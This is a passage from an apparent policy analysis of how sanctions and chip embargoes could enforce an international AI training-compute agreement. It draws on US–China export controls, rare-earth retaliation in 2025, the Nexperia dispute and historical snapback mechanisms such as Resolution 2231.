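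None of this shows that the controls caused the shift. China announced Made in China 2025, its plan to dominate key technologies, in 2015, four years before the US listed Huawei. When the US relaxed its chip controls under President Trump, Beijing kept tightening its own rules on foreign technology, although American chips were better. A government that only wanted the best available hardware would have welcomed those chips. Critics can reply that years of controls had taught Beijing not to trust American suppliers, and nobody can know what it would have done without the controls.

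The effect on private companies is easier to believe. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If Nvidia's chips were freely available, Huawei would therefore have fewer customers willing to put up with its software's faults and help fix them.

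Critics also warned that American chip companies would lose the Chinese revenue that paid for their research. China provides nearly a third of the industry's sales, but Kilcrease cites an early analysis showing that research spending has held up, largely because of worldwide demand for AI.

Both sides may be right, but about different periods. The controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power this decade and made it more likely to be self-sufficient in chips in the next. That tradeoff would be acceptable if an AI agreement needed to hold a violator back for two or three years, but poor if the agreement had to last for decades.

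### What an embargo would do after a breach

Chips that a country has already installed keep working after deliveries stop. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. If China's chips perform like H100s, they could be split into groups of a thousand and complete about 1,100 training runs at the 10^24 FLOP cap every month. An embargo would limit how fast that capacity grew but would not restrict how China used it.

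The true stock may be larger. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the counted chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten, like Barnett, think new chips are much easier to control than existing ones because so few factories make them.

The American controls are also more effective because of the AI race, which an agreement would be meant to stop. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A site that matched the record and then stopped growing would have 30% of the leader's capacity after one year and 9% after two. Under an AI agreement, the other parties would also have stopped growing, so the test would be whether the violator could exceed a fixed cap. Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but at the speeds assumed earlier it could reach Scher and colleagues' cap in about nine hours.

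Rented chips are different because their owner can switch them off. Chinese companies rent a million H100 equivalents abroad, and an embargo would not stop those chips from running if they were in China. Barnett therefore recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving those buyers remote access to large data centres instead. The November 2026 rule could work against this goal. It stops Chinese companies from using American chips now, but it also gives them another reason to buy Huawei's chips, which no foreign government can turn off.

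An embargo would also need the cooperation of every important supplier, which was hard to maintain during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 the US and its allies coordinated their controls on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed product, so members refused to list products they hoped to sell. CoCom had no penalties for members that failed to enforce the rules. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union technology for quieter submarines. An AI agreement could avoid the listing problem by naming the controlled chips in the treaty, before any member had a particular sale to protect.

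### Why denial weakens with time

Barnett gives a wide range for how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, and different values in that range lead to very different conclusions. The table shows how many H100s, running at the speed assumed earlier, would be needed for a 90-day training run that produces a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

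| Years after the breach | Needs fall 3-fold a year | Needs fall 10-fold a year | Needs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 3,200 | 540 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 320 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 32 | 1 |

Chips would not fail fast enough to offset this trend. If a tenth of the violator's chips failed each year, it would still have 73% of them after three years, but even on the slowest estimate it would then need only 4% as many for the same result. The agreement could slow the trend by restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose, but a state that had already broken the cap would probably ignore those restrictions too.

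An embargo is even less effective once the violator has finished training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A shortage would still limit how many copies the violator could run and how many users it could serve. That would hinder a government that wanted AI throughout its economy or army much more than one that wanted a single dangerous capability.

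Denial should therefore start early, but stockpiles can delay its effects. Huawei's reserves of foreign memory lasted about two years after the US cut off the supply. In the middle column of the table, a violator's need for chips falls a hundredfold in that time.

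## Sanctioning a state at the centre of the AI supply chain

A chip embargo works only if the states imposing it control the chips and can withstand the violator's response. Both conditions could hold against a mid-sized country. The US and China are much harder to sanction because each supplies things that other countries need and can't quickly replace. In October 2025 China threatened worldwide restrictions on rare earths, and three weeks later the US agreed to suspend a new export control. That dispute wasn't about an AI agreement, but it is the best evidence of how a main supplier would respond to sanctions under one.

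### Who controls what

No country makes the best AI chips alone. Nvidia designs them in California with American software. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, then joins them to memory from South Korea. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, almost all the processors come from a couple of TSMC's plants. China can do most of these steps itself, at lower quality or on a smaller scale, and it dominates the supply of several materials and electrical parts.

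The shares in the table are rounded industry estimates for 2024 to 2026. The replacement times are rough judgements of how long other suppliers would need to make up most of the lost output.

| Link | Main supplier | Approximate share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | US (Nvidia, Google, AMD) | Over 90% of new AI computing power | 3 to 5 years |
| Chip design software | US (Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens' American subsidiary) | 75% | 5 years or more |
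| Cloud services | US (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | 60 to 65% | Months to move customers, years to build equal capacity |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | 90% | 5 years or more |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% | More than 10 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | 80% | 2 to 4 years |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for silicon | Japan | 90% | 3 to 5 years |
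| Refined rare earths | China | Over 90% | 3 to 10 years |
| Newly produced gallium | China | 99% | 2 to 3 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | China | Over 75% | 3 to 5 years |

TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about four and a half years to go from announcement, in May 2020, to large-scale production, at the end of 2024, even though the company had its own engineers and full access to suppliers.

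Some of these countries control less than the table suggests. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the US could stop Dutch production almost as easily as the Dutch government could. Most foreign chip factories also use American tools, which brings them under the foreign direct product rule.

The parts of the supply chain where China is strongest affect AI less directly. AI chips contain hardly any rare earths, but rare-earth magnets go into hard drives, cooling fans, factory robots and car motors. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that two of the elements, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for the magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Data centres also need batteries and transformers, and China is the largest maker of both. If China cut off these exports, it would slow the construction of new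 data centres and shut car factories long before it stopped any computer already running. Kilcrease adds that China dominates mainstream chips, chip packaging and the final assembly of electronics.

### The confrontation of 2025

President Trump put a 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and doubled it in March, accusing China of doing too little to stop the drug fentanyl from reaching the US. On 2 April he announced another 34%. Two days later China matched the 34% and began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within another week the American tariff on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and the Chinese tariff on American goods 125%, high enough to stop most trade.

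China still allowed rare-earth exports, but its officials were slow to approve licences. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan. In early June the association of European car-parts makers said that several of its members' production lines had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of their licence applications. Factories had begun to close within two months of the announcement, some in countries outside the dispute.

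China can restrict rare earth exports to put pressure on other countries while losing little revenue itself. Its magnet exports earned about $3 billion in 2024, less than 0.1% of its total exports, while the factories that need the magnets produce goods worth far more.

In May the two sides agreed to cut their tariffs, but the US soon accused China of holding back rare earths and stopped sales of chip design software and jet engine parts. Each side relaxed its controls over the summer. China's magnet exports recovered, American software companies resumed their sales, and the US again allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China.

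The second round began on 29 September, when the US extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Kilcrease reports that this could have added more than 20,000 Chinese entities. On 9 October China responded with its broadest controls yet, which covered five more rare earths and some equipment for processing them. It in effect copied the US foreign direct product rule by applying the controls to goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence if the listed materials made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. China also planned to review case by case any exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses.

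Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China agreed to pause the October controls for a year and buy American soybeans again. The US paused its ownership rule for a year and halved the fentanyl tariff.

Kilcrease concludes that the confrontation shifted the balance of coercive leverage against the US. The threat to withhold rare earths had always existed, but American officials had underestimated China's willingness to carry it out. The US also made its export controls negotiable, which earlier administrations had refused to do, so China is likely to ask for more concessions on them.

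Still, China's gains were limited. It stopped a new American measure, and its earlier restrictions helped to restore sales of the H20 chip to China, but the US kept its ban on selling China the best AI chips. China also suspended most of its own October controls before they took effect. The episode suggests that a main supplier can make other states withdraw a new penalty that they do not value highly. It is weaker evidence that a supplier could make them withdraw a penalty for something they regard as a grave danger.

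### The Nexperia stoppage

A dispute over much simpler chips began at almost the same time. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, supplies carmakers with transistors and diodes that often cost only a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy ministry ordered restrictions on Wingtech's control over Nexperia's operations outside China, and an Amsterdam court ruled to the same effect, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The ministry feared that Wingtech would move Nexperia's production and know-how to China.

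On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished about 70% of the company's chips. By the end of the month Honda had stopped production at a car plant in Mexico and cut production in the US and Canada. China began to exempt civilian orders in November, after the truce with the US, and the Dutch ministry suspended its order on 19 November.

By then Nexperia had split in two, and its Dutch side had stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs that hold unfinished chips, to the factories in China. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier. By the end of August a Chinese court had ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). By early November Nexperia had sued Wingtech for an estimated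 $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). The Amsterdam court then imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million, but Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

The two governments had mostly backed down after seven weeks, but the companies were still fighting a year later. The same could happen after governments lift sanctions imposed over a breach of an AI agreement. Governments can restore a licence in a day, but suppliers may no longer trust one another enough to use it.

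### The truce in 2026

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and planned to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The truce has held, but it now runs for months rather than a year. China's pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls was due to end on 10 November, and on 9 November China extended it only to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes this as part of a wider extension while the two governments negotiate a lasting trade deal. Global Rift notes that China never suspended the licensing of the first seven elements.

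China has a second set of controls in reserve. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in response to American chip restrictions, according to 信報財經新聞. These metals go into semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. China suspended the ban as part of the 2025 truce and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January. It still bans exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

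The latest extension came eight days after the US announced its new rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the US persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China nevertheless kept exporting the minerals. It may have thought a January deadline was a better threat than an immediate ban, and it may have wanted to protect the trade talks. Even a large new chip control, then, does not always bring the full retaliation of October 2025.

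### If China broke the limit

Suppose inspectors find China training models far above an agreed cap, and China refuses to stop. The US, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cut off China's access to AI chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power. China responds by refusing all export licences for rare earths, magnets and gallium. The table is a rough guess at what would follow, based mainly on how quickly events moved in 2025.

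| Time after the sanctions | What China would lose | What the senders would lose |
|---|---|---|
| First week | New AI chips, and rented chips abroad equal to about a million H100s | Chip and tool sales to China |
| Months 1 and 2 | Servicing and spare parts for foreign chipmaking machines | Stocks of magnets, then output at the first car plants |
| Months 3 to 6 | Some output from its chip factories as machines break down | Production of cars, electronics, wind turbines and weapons |
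| Months 7 to 12 | Most growth in AI computing beyond what Huawei can supply | Jobs and stable prices, while new magnet plants are still small |
| Second year | Ground to any rival that is still expanding | Less each month, as substitutes arrive |

The sanctions would hurt China's AI industry quickly because so much of its computing power is rented. But the chips inside China would keep running, so China could continue the forbidden training. Voters in the sanctioning countries would start losing their jobs within two or three months.

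China could also try to divide the coalition by granting licences to countries that dropped the sanctions. The EU has begun to prepare for Chinese pressure. *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety* (Ma, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from July that the European Commission was setting up an emergency team. The Commission feared a trade dispute in October, when a temporary arrangement with China on rare-earth exports was due to expire. *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is also working on a "solidarity instrument" to cushion companies against Chinese retaliation. The instrument would need money, and EU members were still arguing over the next budget. Such a fund would make European participation in sanctions more believable, since the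 countries and industries that China hurt most could expect help from the rest.

The coalition would probably not maintain a total embargo on China for long. In October 2025 the US gave way before the new Chinese controls had started, but it was defending only an administrative rule. Governments would endure more to stop a project they thought might kill their citizens, but they would have to keep believing in the danger through months of factory closures while China denied it.

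A ban limited to AI chips and rented computing power would be easier to maintain than broader sanctions. The US has kept controls on advanced chips since 2022, through two administrations and the 2025 confrontation with China, though it has loosened them at times. Kilcrease suggests that technology controls may last longer if they stay below the level that provokes a strong Chinese response. An AI agreement could name the chip ban as the penalty for a breach. China might still retaliate, but against a penalty it had accepted when it signed.

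### If the US broke the limit

An American breach would be even harder to stop, because the US has most of the world's AI computing power. At the speeds assumed earlier, Colossus 2 alone could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes. Other countries could slow the growth of American computing power, but the US already has enough for a very large violation.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When American AI would feel it | What would discourage it |
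|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | New AI processors | Within months | Its need for American weapons and support against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within months | Its alliance with the US, and the threat of tariffs |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and servicing | Months for servicing, years for new machines | NATO, and the American parts in ASML's machines |
| Japan | Photoresist and chipmaking tools | Within months | Its reliance on American forces |
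| China | Rare earths, gallium, batteries and transformers | Months, mainly through delays to new data centres | American tariffs and technology controls |
| EU | Access to its market for American cloud and AI companies | Months, through lost revenue | NATO, and its dependence on American cloud services |

Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop nearly all deliveries of new American AI chips within months, but they are among the least likely countries to try. Taiwan would have to sanction the US, which it relies on to deter a Chinese invasion, and would probably have to do so in partnership with China. South Korea depends on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea, and Kilcrease notes that Trump has threatened it with tariffs merely for investing in the US too slowly.

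European governments depend less on the US, but they too have usually given way. In August 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff and promised large purchases and investments. According to Kilcrease, it did so largely to keep the US committed to Ukraine and NATO. Kilcrease also compares the position of America's trading partners to a prisoner's dilemma: they would probably have done better by resisting together, but none wanted to be left facing high tariffs after the others had made deals.

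The dispute over Greenland in January 2026 went differently. Trump wanted Denmark to sell Greenland, and several European countries sent troops there in support of Denmark. He then threatened them with tariffs of 10 to 25%, but they held firm and he backed down. Kilcrease attributes this to unexpectedly strong European resistance. Allies can therefore resist the United States when they think something vital is at stake. However, they were refusing an American demand, which is easier than making their own demand and starting a trade war to enforce it.

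The EU has a law for economic conflicts with powerful countries. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs, export restrictions, limits on foreign services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. Using it takes time, because the European Commission normally has four months to examine a case and member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. The EU must also try to settle the dispute by negotiation before it acts.

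GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (November 2026) argues that the member states' vote is the weak point. A majority of them must first recognise that coercion is happening, so hesitant governments can block the process before anyone has proposed a response. The paper recommends letting the Commission make that finding while member states keep control over the countermeasures.

Even a faster version of the instrument would be poorly suited to an AI breach. The draft law defined coercion as a foreign country's use or threat of trade or investment measures to interfere in the EU's legitimate choices, according to *The United States Seeks to Counter China's "Economic Coercion"* (2023). An American company that trained a forbidden model in Texas would not meet that definition. The EU could use the instrument only if the US then threatened tariffs to stop Europeans from responding to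 the breach. Sanctions for the breach itself would need the agreement of all 27 members. The instrument is therefore best understood as a way to protect a sender from retaliation, and it could be valuable for that purpose.

That leaves China as the country most likely to punish the US. It has the means, it has used them before, and it doesn't rely on American protection. Other governments might sympathise but would hesitate to join a Chinese campaign against their main ally. China could also respond by leaving the agreement and training larger models itself. If an American president feared Chinese AI, that threat might deter them more than any loss of rare earths, but carrying it out would destroy the agreement.

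### Does mutual dependence make sanctions impossible?

The case that it does has four premises:

1. The US and China each supply goods that the other parties cannot quickly replace.
2. If either were sanctioned, it would withhold those goods.
3. The loss would cost the other parties more than the sanctions were worth to them.
4. Everyone knows this in advance.

If all four are true, no one will impose serious sanctions on the US or China, and neither country will believe a threat of them. In the deterrence model, q (the chance of sanctions after detection) is then close to zero.

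The supply chain map supports the claim about irreplaceable goods, at least for the next few years. The claim about retaliation is well supported for China, which responded to nearly every major American measure in 2025. But China's restraint in November 2026 shows that retaliation is a choice, and a government that expects to need its customers later has some reason to hold back.

Dependence on the sanctioned state can make a broad embargo too costly while leaving narrower sanctions worthwhile. Suppose the other parties value stopping a breach at 100 and think a broad embargo has a 20% chance of stopping it. The embargo is then worth up to 20 to them, so they won't impose it if it would cost them 30, including the cost of retaliation. But a ban on AI chips alone might have a 10% chance of success and cost 5, which makes it worth imposing. If the parties valued stopping the breach at 200,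 the broad embargo would be worth its cost too.

Governments also don't always know in advance how much harm retaliation will do. American officials misjudged China in 2025, and carmakers discovered how much they relied on Nexperia only when supplies stopped. Not knowing this makes governments more likely to impose sanctions, but it also makes sanctions more dangerous, because a government may start a dispute that it can't sustain.

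China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, uses political scientist William Norris's framework to explain why a decade of US–China economic pressure failed. In this framework, pressure works only if the sender needs the trade less than the target does, the target can't buy elsewhere, and the demand is small enough to accept. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. For instance, asking China to give up advanced technology was bound to fail because its leaders see self-sufficiency as essential. A demand to close one undeclared data centre, under a limit that also bound the US, would be much easier to accept.

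People who see mutual dependence as an advantage reply that it gives each side leverage over the other. China can stop American factories, and the US and its allies can keep China from getting the best chips and the machines to make them. Each therefore has something to lose by cheating and a way to respond if the other cheats, which would not be the case if their economies were separate. The truce has worked in roughly this way since October 2025. Both countries suspended measures that they could quickly bring back, and each has kept to the truce partly because the other could reinstate its measures.

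This is a fair description of the truce, but the same threats would have to do more to enforce an AI agreement. China has used its control of minerals to respond to tariffs, chip controls and the expansion of the Entity List. If it also used that control to enforce an AI limit, American leaders might expect to lose their supply over some other dispute even if they complied, which would weaken the deterrent. The two governments would have to reserve particular measures for AI breaches, which is difficult because trade negotiators can always find other uses for them.

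A magnet shortage closes factories within weeks, while a chip embargo takes years to leave a country far behind. In a confrontation that began with a Chinese breach, the senders would therefore come under severe pressure before China did. They could reduce this disadvantage by stockpiling magnets in advance.

### Why the leverage fades

Stocks and substitutes weaken a supplier's threat to cut off a country. For example, if the country needs 48 months to replace the supplier and has a two-month stock, a complete cut-off causes a 46-month shortage. If it first builds up a 12-month stock and gets halfway to replacing the supplier, the shortage falls to 12 months, and with a 24-month stock instead there is no shortage.

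Goods needed only in small quantities are the easiest to stockpile. The US uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year. Even at several times the normal price, a year's supply would cost tens of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of a single large data centre. China's near-monopoly on gallium therefore gives it less leverage than its 99% share suggests, provided that buyers stockpile it in advance. Other goods are harder to stockpile. Photoresist usually expires within a year, and AI chips become outdated. Maintenance can't be stockpiled at all, and older Dutch machines in Chinese factories rely on visits from ASML's engineers to keep running.

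Substitutes take longer to build, but countries build them faster once a supplier has threatened them. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. Japan then invested in an Australian producer, recycled more and redesigned products to use less. Within a decade, Japan had cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. But it still depended heavily on China for the scarcer elements, which is why Suzuki had to stop production in 2025.

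Governments are now spending much more to reduce their dependence on China. In July 2025 the US defence department agreed to buy a stake in the rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, so that it could build a large magnet factory. In October 2026 the EU announced support for 46 critical-mineral projects worth €21 billion, to raise supplies of lithium, gallium and rare earths by 2030 (The News International's *EU prepares for possible China trade war with €21bn minerals push* (2026)). China may retaliate against some of these efforts. It has already threatened to respond if the EU adopts a trade "kill-switch" to defend its market (Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026)).

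China is making the same kind of effort with chips, but it has further to go. If the mineral projects succeed by about 2030 and Kilcrease is right that China needs more than a decade to replace ASML's machines, China's leverage over the other countries will weaken several years before their leverage over China does. An agreement signed now would therefore begin when China could retaliate most effectively. The senders' position would then improve for some years, until Chinese chipmakers caught up.

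If a government stocked up before breaching an agreement, its large purchases of memory, spare parts for chipmaking machines or minerals could show up in trade statistics months before any forbidden training began. These purchases would not prove that it planned a breach, since a cautious government would buy the same things. But inspectors could ask for an explanation while the other parties still had time to slow the deliveries.

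## Sanctions agreed in advance and snapback clauses

In most cases so far, governments chose their sanctions after the offence. They had to agree that it had happened, decide which trade to give up and persuade reluctant partners, while the target prepared. The parties to an AI agreement could settle most of this when they sign it. They would list the breaches, fix a penalty for each and set when it takes effect unless enough of them vote to stop it.

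Sanctions are also easier to negotiate before any violation, because no government yet knows which friend or customer it will have to punish. But governments that fear being accused, fairly or not, will hold out for weak penalties or refuse to sign.

### What the law allows

Many sanctions need no legal justification, because a government can usually refuse a visa or decline to sell chips unless a treaty obliges it to do otherwise. If a sanction would break an obligation, the government imposing it can defend it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that responds to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it must end when the target complies. The rules leave open whether states not injured by the breach may also take countermeasures. This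 is a problem for AI agreements, because a forbidden training run may injure nobody until something goes wrong.

Export bans and punitive tariffs can also break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its security exception lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, for instance in an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 panels rejected the US security defence of its steel tariffs. The US appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings had no effect.

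State assets are harder to take because courts generally cannot seize a foreign central bank's reserves. Lawyers disagree about whether that immunity also stops a government from freezing them. Keeping the money permanently is even more doubtful, since a countermeasure should be reversible. In December 2025, EU leaders failed to agree on a loan to Ukraine backed by Russia's frozen reserves. Belgium, where most of the money is held, feared that it would have to repay Russia if it lost in court. The EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead.

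Consent removes most of these problems. A state can hardly call a penalty unlawful after signing a treaty that provides for it. The parties could promise not to bring WTO complaints about the listed measures, and each could waive immunity for a particular deposit. But their consent would not bind outsiders or take away a private company's right to go to court. For trade with outsiders, the parties could ask the WTO for a waiver. Governments did this in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance rebel armies, because it bans trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme.

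### Automatic punishment before 2015

Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, made sanctions automatic on paper. If a member went to war in breach of its promises, the others agreed to cut off all trade and financial dealings with it immediately. But in 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, and that members could introduce sanctions in stages.

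Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later, the League's Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about 50 members accepted the finding. A committee then had to choose the sanctions, and the main ones began on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion. Members stopped lending to Italy and buying its goods, and they stopped selling it rubber, tin and some other materials. They kept selling it oil, coal and steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

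An oil embargo might have mattered more. In February 1936 the League's experts reported that one would take effect in three to three and a half months, provided that the US, which was not a member, sold Italy no more than usual. An embargo that began in November would therefore have taken effect by early March. By the time the experts reported, it was probably too late for an embargo, and Italian troops took Addis Ababa on 5 May. Britain and France had held back because they feared a war with Italy and wanted its help against Germany. The League ended the sanctions in July.

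In Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant, members had agreed to a total economic cut-off, but not on who would declare the breach or what would happen on which day. When they had to impose sanctions, they bargained over each product instead of applying the total cut-off.

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a US plan for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. States would agree in advance on penalties for five offences, such as possessing a bomb or running a dangerous project without a licence, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the US would give up its own bombs.

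The Soviet Union wanted the US to disarm first and insisted on keeping the veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Dean Acheson, who had helped write the report that Baruch built on, thought the talk of punishment added nothing. He believed that if a great power broke the treaty, other countries would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules were. His objection also applies to AI, although a chip ban gives governments an option short of war.

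Later treaties required less. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the UN. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Syria lost certain rights and privileges after it used chemical weapons. A promise to impose sanctions is worth little if carrying it out takes another vote, as the Security Council's response to Syria showed. In September 2013 the Council resolved to impose measures under its enforcement powers if Syria broke its commitment to disarm. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chlorine. In February 2017 a draft resolution on sanctions won nine votes, enough to pass without a veto, but Russia and China vetoed it.

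National laws can avoid that vote. A 1994 US law required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. In July Congress exempted loans for food exports, because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, which had also tested. By the end of the year the president could waive most of the remaining sanctions. A 1985 law cut off aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this until 1990, despite growing evidence of a bomb, because they needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A mandatory penalty therefore works only if someone other than the government that must apply it decides whether a breach has happened.

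### How Resolution 2231 reversed the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal faced the same difficulty as with Syria. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions. They therefore arranged for the old sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, an arrangement that became known as snapback. The Council adopted it unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, together with the deal annexed to it, sets out these steps:

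1. A participant in the deal takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have 15 days. The board's opinion is not binding.
3. The commission considers the opinion for up to five more days.
4. A participant that is still dissatisfied can notify the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
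5. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
6. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, all six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

In step 5, a permanent member that wants the sanctions restored can veto the resolution that would keep them lifted, and the accused state's allies cannot stop it. The accused state can still avoid the sanctions by satisfying the complaining state, because the process ends if that state tells the Council that the problem is solved.

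If the sanctions return, they do not apply to contracts signed beforehand, so long as the work was consistent with the deal. This exemption was meant to encourage companies to invest in Iran, though many stayed away for fear of American sanctions.

The arrangement had other weaknesses. Its only penalty was the return of all the sanctions, which was too severe for a small breach. It also gave Iran no equivalent remedy. If the other parties failed to deliver sanctions relief, Iran could complain and then stop keeping its own commitments, but they would face no penalty. Going through the Council would only have restored the sanctions on Iran itself. The resolution was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the sanctions had returned first.

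The full process takes up to 65 days. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete about 22 training runs at the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

### The American attempt of 2020

The US left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. On 20 August 2020 it nevertheless notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach and claimed to have started the 30-day snapback period. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the US argued that Resolution 2231 names it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not take away a right under a binding resolution.

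Thirteen of the other 14 members, all but the Dominican Republic, wrote to the Council's president to object, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). They argued that a state that had withdrawn from the agreement was no longer a participant. On 25 August the president, Indonesia's ambassador, said he was "not in the position to take further action". The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) reported that Niger, which took over the presidency in September, upheld that decision. The Council never voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government ignored the claim, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

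The resolution's wording partly supported the American reading, since it lists the participants by name and makes no provision for one that leaves. But even an automatic clause needs someone to start the process, and the drafters had named nobody to rule on whether a complaint was valid. Two successive Council presidents in effect made that ruling by doing nothing.

### The European trigger of 2025

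Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim because they had stayed in the deal. In the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone the expiry date if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. They also had to hurry, because the 30 days would have run past 18 October if they had waited until the second half of September, and because Russia was due to take over the Council presidency at the start of October.

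The Europeans notified the Council on 28 August. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA covering its nuclear sites, including those Israel and the US had bombed in June. Russia said that Iran was making serious progress on the Europeans' conditions. France replied that Iran still had not disclosed the location of about 450 kg of enriched uranium. Both sides could claim to be right because conditions such as "serious" negotiations were so loose.

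South Korea, as president of the Security Council, put forward the required resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). In the vote on 19 September, Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported the resolution, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). It fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto.

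A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months. The proposal failed by the same count, 4 to 9 with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, although Russia's representative had already told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

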